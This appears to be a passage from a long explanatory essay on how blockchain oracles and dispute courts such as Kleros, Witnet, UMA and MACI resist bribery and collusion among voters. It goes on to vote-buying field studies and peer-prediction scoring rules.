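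The formula seems to give Arthur's chance of winning, not the probability that each voter backs him. If 100 voters each backed Arthur with a probability of 60%, he would win about 97% of the time, and any of them would do better to switch to Beatrix and collect her bribe. A voter is indifferent when Arthur has a 60% chance of winning, which happens when each voter backs him about 51% of the time. So the vote ends up close to even whatever the bids are, and the loser pays close to the maximum. Arthur would owe about £1,500 if he lost, which is more than the £1,000 he was trying to steal.

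That is a real deterrent, and according to the post it works best when a briber can't tell how rich his opponents are. But the higher bid has the better chance whether or not it supports the truth. Some voters will vote honestly whatever they are offered, or won't hear about the bribes, which helps Beatrix a little. Her side is also harder to organise if it consists of ten thousand small bettors, because each would rather somebody else put up the money.

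A reply to the post cites a takeover fight, Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides made offers of this kind to shareholders. In 1985 Mesa offered $54 a share for enough of Unocal to take control. Unocal's board promised to buy the remaining shares for debt worth $72 a share if Mesa succeeded. A shareholder who expected Mesa to win would then do better to keep her shares and wait for the $72. If enough shareholders did so, Mesa would fail and Unocal would owe them nothing. Unocal's offer fits Miller's pattern more closely than Mesa's, since Mesa meant to pay if it won.

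### Appeals and the lone honest juror

Kleros, a system on Ethereum that settles disputes by drawing jurors at random, allows appeals so that a wrong ruling can be corrected (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros*). People stake a token called PNK, and their chance of being drawn rises with their stake. A losing party who pays the fees can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of 3 can be followed by panels of 7, 15 and then 31. When the appeals end, Kleros pays the jurors in every round according to the final ruling. Those who agreed with it split the fees and forfeited deposits from their own round.

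A bribed majority in an early round may therefore lose in a later one. If all but one of the jurors on a panel take the bribe and a later panel rules for the truth, the honest juror collects the whole panel's fees and all the other jurors' deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

A briber has to offer every juror more than the prize for being the only honest one, because any of them could refuse. With M jurors, a fee of f each and a deposit of d each, the lone honest juror gains Mf + (M − 1)d and a liar loses d, so the bribe must exceed M(f + d) per juror. If every juror takes the bribe and the truth then wins on appeal, the briber owes more than M²(f + d). The figures below use a fee of £1 and a deposit of £10.

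| Jurors on the panel | Bribe needed for each | Money needed for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £33 | £99 |
| 7 | £77 | £539 |
| 15 | £165 | £2,475 |
| 31 | £341 | £10,571 |

*Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) finds the same growth in a game where n computers decide whether to raise an alarm and face a penalty λ for failing to. Bribing them all to keep quiet is always profitable if the attacker stands to gain more than λn(n − 1), and never profitable if the gain is below λn. With ten computers and a £10 penalty, those limits are £900 and £100.

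William George and Clément Lesaege of Kleros analysed how voters might exploit this, and a reply to the bidding-war post summarises their result. If there are appeals and the winning voters split a fixed total, voters can profit by trying to exhaust the briber. Suppose he has £5,000. He can cover the panels of 3, 7 and 15, which need £3,113 in total, but not the panel of 31. If the case gets that far, the truth should win, and he will owe money to everybody who took his bribe in the earlier rounds. In the equilibrium George and Lesaege describe, voters choose at random between the two answers, and some try to force an appeal, hoping his money runs out. Unlike a bidding war, this doesn't need a rich opponent, but somebody still has to pay for the appeals.

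The briber can avoid most of the cost by making a narrower promise. If he offers the bribe only to jurors in whichever round turns out to be the last, no later panel can reward a lone honest juror. For a final panel of 31, he would need about £320, enough to pay 15 jurors in a narrow defeat, instead of £10,571. But he loses influence over the earlier rounds. A juror who expects an appeal, and expects the truth to win it, has no reason to vote the briber's way, because the bribe would go to other jurors.

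### What jurors did with real bribes

People have tried these bribes on Kleros. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports on a pilot in which people submitted pictures of "doges", dogs from an internet joke, and jurors ruled on disputed entries. Attackers submitted pictures of cats. Some wrote on the picture that they would share their payout with jurors who voted for it, and got very few votes. Others used contracts that guaranteed a p+ε bribe.

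The attackers offered jurors the bribe in the first two rounds of each of six disputes. In two of those disputes, the cat won one round in each by two votes to one but lost in the end. In one of the two, a community member paid for a further appeal, where no bribe was offered, and the cat lost by 14 votes to none.

A seventh dispute, which tested the last-round version, went through all five appeals the pilot allowed, so the jurors on the sixth panel knew that the bribe applied to them. The cat lost by 98 votes to 24, although the theory predicted that they would all vote for it. Across the rounds where the contracts guaranteed the bribe, about a fifth of the 163 votes went to the cats.

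Most jurors seemed to have made up their minds about bribes in general. Of the ten who voted more than once on such cases, only two changed sides. One of those two refused when ε was 1 and accepted when it was 300.

Kleros offers several explanations for the refusals. The jurors were enthusiasts who wanted the project to succeed. Working out that the bribe was profitable took some reading, and jurors could not easily check an attacker's contract for trapdoors. Several also said that the bribes were too small, which is the most worrying explanation because it suggests that some of them would have accepted a larger one. The 49 addresses behind the stakes are also a small and friendly sample compared with the holders of a token that anybody can buy. Still, a briber needs a majority to avoid paying, and this one would have had to pay the fifth who accepted.

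### Holding a verdict through three appeals

A similar court for the blockchain Solana puts a price on bribing every panel. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, starts with 3 jurors and allows three appeals, to 7, 15 and 31. A briber who wants to keep a false verdict needs a majority on every panel, which means 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors. Each of them gives up a fee f and risks a penalty λ, so the bribes cost at least

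30(f + λ).

With a first panel of J jurors, holding the verdict through m appeals costs at least (J + 1)(2^(m+1) − 1)(f + λ)/2. In Schuh's worked example, a client and a developer dispute 2,000 USDC (a token worth about a dollar), with f at 5 and λ at 200. If the penalty is also in USDC, holding the verdict through all three appeals costs at least 6,150 USDC, just over three times the amount in dispute. Buying only the first panel costs 410 USDC.

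The larger figure depends on the victim appealing every false verdict, and Schuh acknowledges that nothing forces her to. She has to put up 75 USDC for the first appeal, 155 for the second and 315 for the third, although a little under half of that is a bond that she gets back. She would probably pay this to recover 2,000 USDC but not 200. The attacker can also offer her money to let the deadline pass. If she is sure of winning on appeal, she will want almost the whole 2,000, which leaves him no profit. If she is doubtful or short of cash, she may accept much less.

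With a p+ε bribe, the formula gives the amount the briber must hold ready, since he pays nothing if the verdict he wants stands. It underestimates that amount, because f + λ is what a juror gives up when the rest of her panel is honest, and the lone honest juror's prize is much larger. Schuh responds that each appeal makes the attack bigger, and that a false final verdict would destroy the value of the token that the attacker had to hold. The second point also applies to cartels that bribe nobody.

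### Hiding the votes or drawing one at random

*Collusion-Proof Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Braun and Haeusle, 2023) adapts Dal Bó's bribe to organisations governed by token voting. Token holders vote on whether to confiscate the stake of a service provider who has cheated, and if they acquit him, the tokens lose value. The cheat promises each voter a tiny sum for acquitting him, plus compensation for her loss on the tokens if her vote is decisive. Under majority rule everyone accepts, and he keeps his stake for close to nothing. The main exception is an organisation where one person holds more than half the votes.

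"Collusion Resistance in Truth-by-Consensus Oracles" proposes two changes to the voting. Suppose the tokens are worth £1 million in total and a wrongful acquittal would reduce their value by 20%, or £200,000.

- Under masked voting, nobody can see how individuals voted, so the cheat can make his bribes depend only on the result. He then has to compensate the holders of half the tokens, which costs £100,000.
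- Under stochastic voting, the organisation draws one vote at random, with a chance proportional to the holder's tokens, and that vote decides. A voter's influence no longer depends on what the others do, so he can't make her vote worthless by buying theirs.

Random voting helps only if some voters hold a lot of tokens. A voter with 1% of them has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome and would lose £2,000 from a wrongful acquittal, so she will sell her vote for a little over £20. A hundred such voters would cost the cheat about £2,000. A voter with 20% has a 20% chance of deciding and would lose £40,000, so she will sell for a little over £8,000, and five of them would cost him about £40,000. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that small voters are cheap to bribe in blockchains too.

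Braun and Haeusle present the result as relevant to oracles, but their voters earn nothing for agreeing with each other. In an oracle that pays for agreement, drawing one vote at random doesn't stop Miller's bribe. A voter who tells the truth earns P if the drawn vote is honest and nothing if it is false. A voter who lies earns P + ε if the drawn vote is honest and P if it is false, so lying is still dominant. Drawing one vote at random would also make ordinary mistakes more damaging. If 90 of 100 voters know the right answer, majority rule always finds it, but a random draw misses it one time in ten.

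Masked voting protects an oracle better, because a briber who can't tell the liars from the honest voters can't reward only the liars. But Braun and Haeusle warn that it may fail if a few people hold most of the votes, or if a false result barely affects the price of the tokens. In their model, the difficulty of finding and contacting voters also helps protect large networks, though they note that bribery already happens openly in some organisations through services built for it.

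### Bribery contracts

A public contract makes it much easier for a briber to find voters and convince them that they will be paid. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built three such contracts targeting Ethereum's validators, the people who lock up coins and vote on which version of the ledger is correct. The briber deposits money and specifies a message. A validator signs the message and submits the signature to the contract, which checks it and pays her in the same transaction. In the contract that buys votes, posting an offer costs about $2 in fees and accepting one costs about $1.50.

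Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that an attacker could use it to replace a block of the ledger for less than 0.09 ether in bribes, or about $334, although validators had staked about $115 billion. The attack works at that price only if enough validators take the money. By their formula, an attacker who holds 10% of the stake and gets to propose two blocks in a row needs validators with about 48% of the remaining stake to accept. If only a fifth accepted, as in the Kleros pilot, the attack would fail.

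These contracts pay participants for following the briber's instructions, whether or not the attack succeeds. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) calls this guided bribing and distinguishes it from effective bribing, where the briber pays only if the attack succeeds. Miller's bribe is owed only if the attack fails, so it is the only one of the three that can succeed without the briber paying anyone.

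Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion*, show that a briber willing to share his profits can remove the recruits' risk without insuring them against failure. Voters join his contract by putting down a deposit, and the attack goes ahead only if more than half the voting power joins. If too few join, everybody votes honestly and gets her deposit back. Otherwise the contract tells them to attack, pays them a share of the profits and burns the deposit of anyone who disobeys. Joining may leave a voter better off than staying out, and can't leave her worse off.

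Such a contract undermines two premises of the double-agent incentive. A recruit doesn't have to guess whether the others will follow, because the attack starts only once they have committed, and she can't profit by betraying them if the deposit is large enough. But the contract must be able to detect who disobeyed. Ethereum's validators sign their votes, so a program can check them. A briber who wants to corrupt an oracle needs equally good evidence of how each voter voted.

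## Whether a briber can check how someone voted

The strongest kind of double agent takes the briber's money and votes honestly anyway. Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues expect Witnet's voters to do this, because a bribed voter can "lie to the briber and earn both the reward and the bribe". This works only if the briber cannot check her vote.

In the example with 100 voters, a £100 pot and £10 deposits, a briber offers £15 for a vote for the false answer, whichever answer wins. If a voter expects a close result either way, being in the majority is worth £11.57 to her.

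| | The false answer wins | The true answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes for the false answer and collects the bribe** | £26.57 | £5.00 |
| **She votes for the true answer and gets no bribe** | −£10.00 | £11.57 |
| **She votes for the true answer and collects the bribe anyway** | £5.00 | £26.57 |

If the briber can check votes, the voter has to choose between the top two rows, and lying pays better once she thinks the false answer has about a 15% chance of winning. If he can't, she collects the £15 however she votes and chooses between the top row and the bottom one. The bribe is then part of every payoff, so it doesn't affect her choice, and the threshold goes back to 50%. The same would be true of a £15,000 bribe.

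The p+ε bribe also fails if nobody can prove how they voted. If the truth won, all 100 voters would claim to have voted for the false answer, and the briber would have to pay all of them or none.

The briber could pay according to the result, which is public. But then each recruit gets paid if the false answer wins, however she voted, and her own vote matters only in a near tie. He can still influence her opinion of the other voters, because a public offer of £15 might persuade her that they have fewer scruples than she does and that the false answer will win.

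### Witnet's three conditions

The Witnet paper's three conditions are that voters can't identify each other, can't communicate, and can't prove what they reported before the network hands out rewards and reputation. Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues say their protocol makes bribery useless because voters have no chance to reveal or prove their votes.

A briber doesn't need to know who the voters are. He can publicly offer £15 to any account that reports the false answer on a given question, and whichever accounts Witnet draws for the task can accept. The voters don't need to communicate with each other either, since each can read the offer and knows that the others can too. In the 2017 design, anyone watching the ledger can also see the whole panel before the votes are opened, because each voter attaches to her sealed vote the proof that the network drew her for the task.

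The remaining condition, about proof, has a time limit. After Witnet's voters reveal their answers, a miner compares them in the next block and settles who gains or loses reputation. The answers are therefore on a public ledger, next to the accounts that gave them, one step before the rewards are final. Even if the rewards were settled first, a briber would only have to wait a few minutes to check the answers.

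In the discussion under *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, somebody suggested hiding the validity of each vote until the end of an election. Buterin replied that he had considered such schemes and that a briber who is "a little more patient" defeats all of them. The double agent is safe only if her vote can never be proved.

### What a sealed vote gives away

With commit-reveal, a voter can prove her vote to a briber before the votes are revealed. The fingerprint on the ledger is computed from her vote and a secret number, so if she gives him both, he can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Evidence that lets a voter prove to someone else how she voted is called a receipt.

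Schuh admits that jurors in Accord, the Solana court, can issue such receipts, and doesn't claim to prevent it. The receipts are hard to fake because a juror can prove only the vote she sealed, so a double agent who sealed an honest vote can't prove to the briber that she voted as he wanted. Witnet's 2017 rules use no secret number, so a briber can check a vote with little help from the voter.

Receipts also let a coordinator count his votes while the voting is still open. In the earlier example, 70 recruits who each kept their promise 70% of the time gave the cartel only a 35% chance of winning. With receipts, the coordinator can see that he has 49 votes and keep recruiting until he has 51. He can also show the receipts to a wavering recruit, who then has little reason to think that the truth will win.

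Letting voters replace their sealed votes before the deadline doesn't solve the problem, because a voter can lock money in a contract that returns it only if nobody shows that she changed her vote (Ethereum Foundation post).

UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that bribes are unenforceable because no one can check a vote "until after the fact". UMA runs the oracle that settles disputed bets on Polymarket, and its voters have a day to seal their votes and a day to open them. But a contract can hold the briber's money until the votes are opened and then pay whoever voted for the false answer. On Curve, an exchange whose token holders vote on where to send rewards, outside projects openly pay for votes. UMA explains that this is possible only because anyone can verify the votes, but anyone can also verify UMA's votes once they are opened a day later.

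UMA also reports that it has settled more than 55,000 questions, 98.2% of them without a dispute. About a thousand were disputed, but we can't infer from these figures whether anyone seriously tried to bribe the voters.

Sealed votes are still worth having. George argues in *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design* that most jurors aren't malicious and will keep their votes to themselves, so less information gets around than in an open vote. But jurors have to come back to reveal their votes, and Kleros punishes those who forget as if they had never voted, so it lets each court decide whether to use sealed voting.

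### Voters who tie their own hands

An oracle could try to punish voters for disclosing their votes. Truthcoin's whitepaper proposed that anyone who learns a voter's secret number before the opening could use it to take a penalty from her, so a voter who told a briber her number would be trusting him with her deposit. Kleros planned to adopt the idea but then found a way around it.

*Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a discussion on Ethereum's research forum, describes the trick. The voter makes a contract with herself that burns a deposit unless she later opens a vote for the false answer. She discloses no secret, so there is nothing to punish, but everybody can see that she would do worse by voting honestly. In the example with 100 voters, a voter who is certain that the truth will narrowly win gives up £21.57 by lying, so she has to deposit slightly more than that. If she votes as promised,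 she gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money for a few days.

A voter can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With it, she can prove that her fingerprint contains the false answer without revealing the secret number. One participant in the discussion adds that the oracle's contract has to list in advance the kinds of proof it will punish, but a voter can invent a new kind afterwards. George calls this a cat-and-mouse game. Schuh, whose paper appeared in October 2026, leaves a penalty for early disclosure to future versions of Accord.

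A briber doesn't need proof of how a token holder voted if the holder hands over the tokens, because the briber can then cast the vote. UMA gives the example of the blockchain Steem in 2020, when Justin Sun, the founder of a rival network, allied with exchanges such as Binance and Huobi. The exchanges used tokens they held for customers to vote out the people who ran Steem.

Borrowing votes can be much cheaper than buying them. In the earlier example, all VoteCoins together were worth £1 million and earned 10% a year in fees. A briber who buys 51% of them pays £510,000 and is left with coins that his own lie has devalued. If he borrows them for a ballot period of eight weeks, he can pay the lenders about £7,800 to match the fees they would have earned. The lenders bear the fall in price, but each has too few coins to prevent it by refusing to lend.

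Secure hardware lets a voter keep her tokens and sell only the vote. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program the machine's owner cannot read or change, and can prove to someone elsewhere which program is running. If that program holds the key to a voter's account, it can let her spend her tokens freely but sign only the vote she has sold.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working vote-buying scheme for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) on Ethereum. The scheme, which they call a Dark DAO, pays people only if they vote as directed and keeps secret who has joined. A second version is easier to use but hides less.

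Austgen and colleagues don't consider Dark DAOs a threat at present. In most DAOs a few large holders decide the votes, so nobody needs a system for bribing many voters. But they prove that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as voting power spreads out. An oracle with well-distributed votes, which Sztorc's competition among voters requires, would be the natural target.

### Betting against people who disclose

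Since an oracle can't list every kind of proof, Buterin's side bets penalize a voter for revealing her vote by any means. A bettor who stakes N on a voter's answer wins N(1 − P) from her if he is right and pays her NP if he is wrong, where P is that answer's final share of the votes. He can bet without evidence if he has a good idea of how she voted. So the bet works against a voter who discloses her secret number, gives a zero-knowledge proof, or has locked up her own money.

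Buterin's simplest case is a group of people who each contribute a 0 or a 1 to a shared random number. If one of them convinces someone that she is even 51% likely to choose 1, he can bet on it and win money from her on average. He can bet anonymously, so she can't prove that he betrayed her. To make him harder to identify, Buterin suggests requiring each bettor to bet against several voters picked partly at random, or keeping the bets secret until many rounds later.

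In an oracle, the size of the punishment depends on how many people lie. These are the losses of a cartel member who proves her vote to someone who then bets £10 against her.

| Share voting for the false answer | She loses on the bet | She gains or loses on the vote itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £9.00 | −£10.00 |
| 51% | £4.90 | £11.57 |
| 90% | £1.00 | £2.22 |
| 100% | nothing | £1.00 |

In a cartel of 51, bets totalling about £22 against a member would leave her no better off than if everybody had voted honestly. Her fellow members might place those bets, since they know how she voted and the other members can't tell who is betting. But if the whole electorate lies, a bet against any one liar wins nothing, so the bets are a good defence against small cartels but don't help against a lie that everyone already votes for.

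They also hurt honest voters whom others know to be honest. If the truth wins by 60 votes to 40, anyone who bet £10 that such a voter would tell the truth wins £4 from her. A public record of honesty therefore costs a voter money on the questions where an oracle most needs honest voters.

Buterin would partly remedy griefing (bets that serve only to expose a voter to risk) by allowing larger stakes only to people who claim to know more. If 10% of voters are likely to choose some answer, a bettor could stake up to $1 on a voter being more than 11% likely to choose it, $2 on 12%, and so on up to $40 on 50%. Someone who knows nothing and makes the $40 bet wins $20 one time in ten and loses $20 the other nine times, an average loss of $16. The voter makes money on average, though she might still prefer not to bet. A bettor who does know something earns an amount that grows with the square of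 his advantage.

Kleros studied how to apply these bets in its own courts, mainly to stop an attacker from shifting the Schelling point by announcing her votes in advance. In the forum thread *Research on anti-pre-revelation games*, a reader asked how a bettor could know whom to bet against when jurors are strangers. The answer was that he shouldn't be able to unless a juror reveals herself, for example with a public contract that burns her deposit. Kleros described the work as research and did not schedule it for its next release. Even if adopted, the bets would not stop a private pact among friends who trust each other not to bet.

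### Ballots that leave no receipt

One participant in the Kleros discussion concluded that nobody can stop a voter from proving how she voted if she wants to. Buterin disagreed, because cryptographers have designed voting systems that leave the voter with no proof to share. These systems depend on servers that enough people trust.

Nineteenth-century reforms to paper elections kept bribers from checking how people voted. Parties used to print their own ballots, whose size and style showed everyone in the room how a person was voting. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) dates the modern secret ballot to 1856, when Australian colonies made all ballots identical. Each voter marked the ballot alone and, after dropping it in the box, could claim to have voted for anyone.

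Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra applied the idea to electronic voting in 1994 and called it receipt-freeness. A system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to. This is difficult in electronic systems because a voting program takes the voter's choice and some random numbers and produces an encrypted ballot. If the ballot appears on a public ledger, she can give the inputs to the briber, who can run the program again and check that it produces the same ballot. The early receipt-free designs relied on a voting booth or an untappable channel between the voter and the authorities, neither of which exists on the internet.

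Coercion resistance is a stricter requirement, for cases where someone gives the voter orders during the election. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) defines it by two conditions. The voter must have a method of evading the orders that almost always works, and the coercer must be unable to tell evasion from obedience, except by what can be inferred from the election result.

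Qiao and colleagues examine Loki, a 2024 system that lets people vote again after being forced to vote. Each ballot includes a hidden list of the voter's earlier free ballots. Under pressure, she gives the coercer a wrong list, and the server silently ignores any ballot that carries it. But early in an election she has cast few ballots, so there are few possible lists, and the coercer can try them all. They then prove a more general result for a large class of systems, including all the well-known ones. No such system can protect a voter from coercion at the last minute unless she and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. Otherwise the coercer can learn everything she knows, and the system cannot tell them apart.

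An open oracle has no natural point at which a voter and a registrar could agree on such a secret, because anyone can generate an account or buy a coin without meeting a registrar.

### An operator who can see the votes

Buterin's *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI, 2019) adapts these ideas to blockchains. Each voter registers a key, and an operator publishes a key that everyone uses to encrypt their messages. A message can contain a vote or a request to replace the sender's key. A voter can deceive a briber as follows.

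1. She sends a message that replaces her old key with a new one.
2. She signs a vote for the false answer with the old key, and shows this message to the briber.
3. She signs a vote for the true answer with the new key.

The operator decrypts the messages in order, ignores the false vote because its key is out of date, and counts the true one. The briber can verify that an encrypted vote for the false answer is on the ledger, but he can't tell whether it counts. The message that cancelled it looks like any other, and nothing visible links it to the voter. The operator then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that he followed the rules.

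A voter could sell the briber her key instead of a receipt. Buterin discourages this with a deposit that anyone who holds the key can take. He also notes that the briber would have to race her to replace the key and would win only about half the time.

Participants in the discussion soon found that the order of the messages creates a weakness. Whoever sends the first message can prove that no earlier message changed her key. If she votes and then immediately switches to a key that nobody holds, she has permanently proved how she voted. Later voters can together provide almost as strong a proof. Suppose the ledger contains one message of unknown content, followed by messages from ten people who each vote and destroy their key. The unknown message can have cancelled at most one of those votes, so the briber knows he is getting at least nine and can set his price accordingly. Buterin's fix is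 to have every voter's software replace the key at the very start, or to let the operator collect replacements before voting opens.

The operator is a harder problem. He can't falsify the result, because he couldn't produce a valid proof of it, but he can read every message and knows which votes counted. A briber working with him can therefore check how everyone voted. *Welcome to MACI*, by PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind the current software, states that MACI resists collusion only if the operator is honest. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes a change that would keep votes private even from a dishonest operator, but resistance to bribery would still depend on him. Dividing the job among several operators would force a briber to corrupt more than one.

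In June 2026 Buterin was still looking for a way to remove the operator. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that he hopes program obfuscation, which encrypts a program so that it can run without revealing how it works, could support such voting without a trusted committee. There is no usable version yet.

MACI also assumes that each person has one key. Buterin says that any such system needs to verify identities, because otherwise one person could acquire many identities and collude with himself. Truthcoin and Witnet's current design give weight to coins without verifying identities, so a briber who has bought or borrowed the coins doesn't need receipts.

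MACI also doesn't prevent bribery through secure hardware, which Buterin listed as an unsolved problem from the start. MACI's protection depends on the voter being able to replace her key in secret, and a chip that holds the key can block the replacement. *Liquefaction* (2024) argues that Dark DAOs effectively break the well-known coercion-resistant systems, including MACI, because their designers never considered that a voter might not fully control her own key.

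### Rewards as receipts

Even with a perfectly secret ballot, an oracle would have a difficulty that elections don't, because it has to pay jurors for voting for the winning answer. As George points out, its contract must eventually see all the votes to reward some jurors and penalise others.

Hiding the votes wouldn't stop a briber from checking them if the payments were public. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows the result and sees that a voter lost £10 knows how she voted. This is very convenient for a briber who uses the p+ε scheme, since he owes money only if the truth wins, and then only to voters who lost their deposits, so he can use those losses as proof of how they voted.

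An oracle that pays voters for many questions at once hides some of how they voted, but not all of it. Suppose the oracle pays £1 for each correct answer, charges £10 for each wrong one, and settles up after forty questions. A voter who agrees with the majority every time receives £40, and one who dissents once receives £29. The briber can't see which question she dissented on, but he can guess if she is a reliable voter and only one question was worth a bribe.

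The operator could instead keep the balances encrypted and prove that he had updated them correctly. But a voter must be able to read her own balance to be paid, and she could then probably show it to the briber. A participant in the MACI discussion who asked how voters would get their deposits back saw the same danger, because a withdrawal signed with the original key would be evidence that the voter had never replaced it.

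An oracle could pay voters a flat fee for taking part. The payments wouldn't reveal how anyone voted, but they also wouldn't give voters a reason to find out the answer. Payments meant to make voters honest also let a briber check how they voted, and none of the designs described here removes this conflict without trusting somebody.

### Vote buying under a secret ballot

People buy votes in Argentina, Mexico, Nigeria, Kenya and many other countries with a secret ballot, so bribery is not pointless just because voters can't prove how they voted.

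*Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente, 2014) tests whether vote buying works in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state with fewer than 200,000 people. According to Green, in *Brief 20*, 64% of the people Vicente polled had seen vote buying in their area. Before the presidential election of 30 July 2006, the National Electoral Commission sponsored a campaign against vote buying in 40 randomly chosen census areas, with 10,000 leaflets stressing that it was illegal. Vicente's *Fieldwork in São Tomé and Príncipe (West Africa)* describes household surveys before and after the vote, with 1,034 interviews in 50 of the country's 149 census areas. He also used the official results for each area.

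The campaign reduced the influence of money on how people voted, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent. Vicente infers that vote buying had been bringing people to the polls and helping challengers. So the payments had an effect, although the buyers had no obvious way to enforce the deal. Part of the explanation may be that a candidate's agent can see who turns out to vote, even without seeing how they vote.

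A field experiment in the Philippines came closer to testing the double agent. In *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (2018), Hicken, Leider, Ravanilla and Yang asked some randomly chosen voters to promise before a local election not to take money from candidates. They asked others to promise to vote according to their conscience even if they took it, which is nearly what Witnet's designers expect voters to do. Most people agreed to the promise not to take money, and it cut vote selling by 10.9 percentage points in the race with the smallest payments. The promise to vote by conscience was significantly less effective. Hicken and colleagues suggest that voters only partly foresee how tempted they will be.

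Evidence from Uganda points the other way. In *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?*, Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) studied a campaign against vote buying that reached about half a million voters in 1,427 villages before the 2016 elections. Candidates handed out as many gifts as before, but votes moved from the well-funded incumbents, who did most of the vote buying, to poorer challengers. Many people seem to have taken the gifts and voted as they pleased.

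The results suggest that secrecy allows bribed voters to act as double agents, but that not all of them will, because some people who take money feel they owe something for it. Secrecy might work better in an oracle than in an election, because an oracle's voters are mostly strangers to the briber, and one who betrays him also earns the honest reward if the truth wins. But nobody has run a comparable experiment on an oracle with unprovable votes.

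Vicente's turnout figures suggest another risk. A briber who can't check how people vote may still be able to check whether they vote, and can pay honest voters to stay away. Suppose 30 of 100 voters would lie anyway, because they have bet on the false answer, and 70 would tell the truth. If the briber can buy provable votes, he needs 21 honest voters to change sides. If he can only buy absences, he needs 41 to stay home, so secrecy roughly doubles the number of people he has to pay. A penalty for not voting, like the one in Kleros, raises the price of each absence. Hiding who took part would prevent the trade, but that is also difficult. Loki's server adds dummy ballots to do this, but Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer could still detect when a voter had obeyed an order to abstain.

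## Peer prediction: paying for reports that predict other reports

Paying voters for agreement can discourage honest reports even when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an oracle has to report whether a region's wheat harvest was good or bad, with both equally likely beforehand. Each voter inspects one random field and reports whether the crop there is healthy or has failed. In a good year 90% of the fields are healthy, and in a bad year 60% are.

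A voter who finds a failed field should be 80% sure that the year was bad. But most fields are healthy even in a bad year, so she should expect most other voters to have found a healthy one. If the oracle pays her for matching the majority, she does best to report a healthy field. Every other voter with a failed field has the same incentive, so the oracle receives only reports of healthy fields. Honest reports from 100 voters would have settled the question, since about 10 would find failed fields in a good year and about 40 in a bad one.

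Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. (This is Nolan Miller, not the Andrew Miller who thought of the p+ε bribe.) The method pays each person for how well her report predicts somebody else's. They had product reviews in mind. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage her from complaining.

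### Scoring a forecast

Peer prediction uses payment rules from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and we pay her £1 times the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she announces a probability r of rain, she expects to earn 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) pounds, which rises with r, so she should announce 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects the most by announcing exactly what she believes. The simplest one pays the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes p and announces r, she expects

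p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, but adding a constant turns the scores into ordinary pay without changing anyone's incentives.

Miller and colleagues compare this rule with two others. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the announced probabilities and outcome k occurs, the three rules pay:

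- logarithmic: ln rₖ
- quadratic: 2rₖ − Σ rⱼ²
- spherical: rₖ / √(Σ rⱼ²)

They find the three rules about equally good. The logarithmic rule sets no lower limit on payments, so a forecaster who gave almost no chance to something that then happened could owe a very large sum, while the other two keep every payment within fixed limits.

### Predicting what another voter found

An oracle scores a voter against another voter's report, because nobody checks the harvest itself. She reports only what she saw, and the oracle uses that to forecast the other voter's report.

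In an easier version of the harvest, 80% of the fields are healthy in a good year and 30% in a bad one. A voter who finds a healthy field should put the probability of a good year at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 72.7%. The chance that another voter also found a healthy field is then 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3, or 66.4%. By the same calculation, a voter who finds a failed field should put the chance that another voter found a healthy one at 41.1%.

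The oracle therefore enters a forecast of 66.4% for her if she reports a healthy field and 41.1% if she reports a failed one. These are her expected scores under the logarithmic rule, assuming the other voter is honest.

| What she found | She reports it truthfully | She reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy field | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| A failed field | −0.68 | −0.81 |

Honest reporting scores better in both rows because it makes the oracle's forecast equal to the voter's own belief. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic if she trusts the oracle to do it. The rule also fixes the harder version at the start of this section, where a voter with a failed field now scores −0.64 for reporting the failure and −0.68 for hiding it.

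Those margins are small, but the oracle can choose how much money each point is worth. In the easier version, a voter loses about 0.13 points by lying, so a £4 bribe fails if a point is worth more than about £31. In the harder version, she loses less than 0.04 points, so a point has to be worth about £106 to defeat the same bribe. The oracle also has to make the trip to the field worthwhile. A voter who stays at home and reports a healthy field scores −0.72 on average, and one who goes and tells the truth scores −0.66, so if the trip costs £6, a point must be worth at least £100.

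The oracle needs to know the 50%, the 80% and the 30% before anyone votes, and the voters must accept them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, which is reasonable for restaurants and perhaps for harvests, but much harder for a referendum that happens once. Voters may also have private information. If a voter has heard that drought hit most of the region, the oracle's forecast will no longer match her belief, and she may misreport her field to bring the two closer. The proposed remedy is to let voters report what they believe beforehand as well as what they then saw.

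### When everybody reports a healthy field

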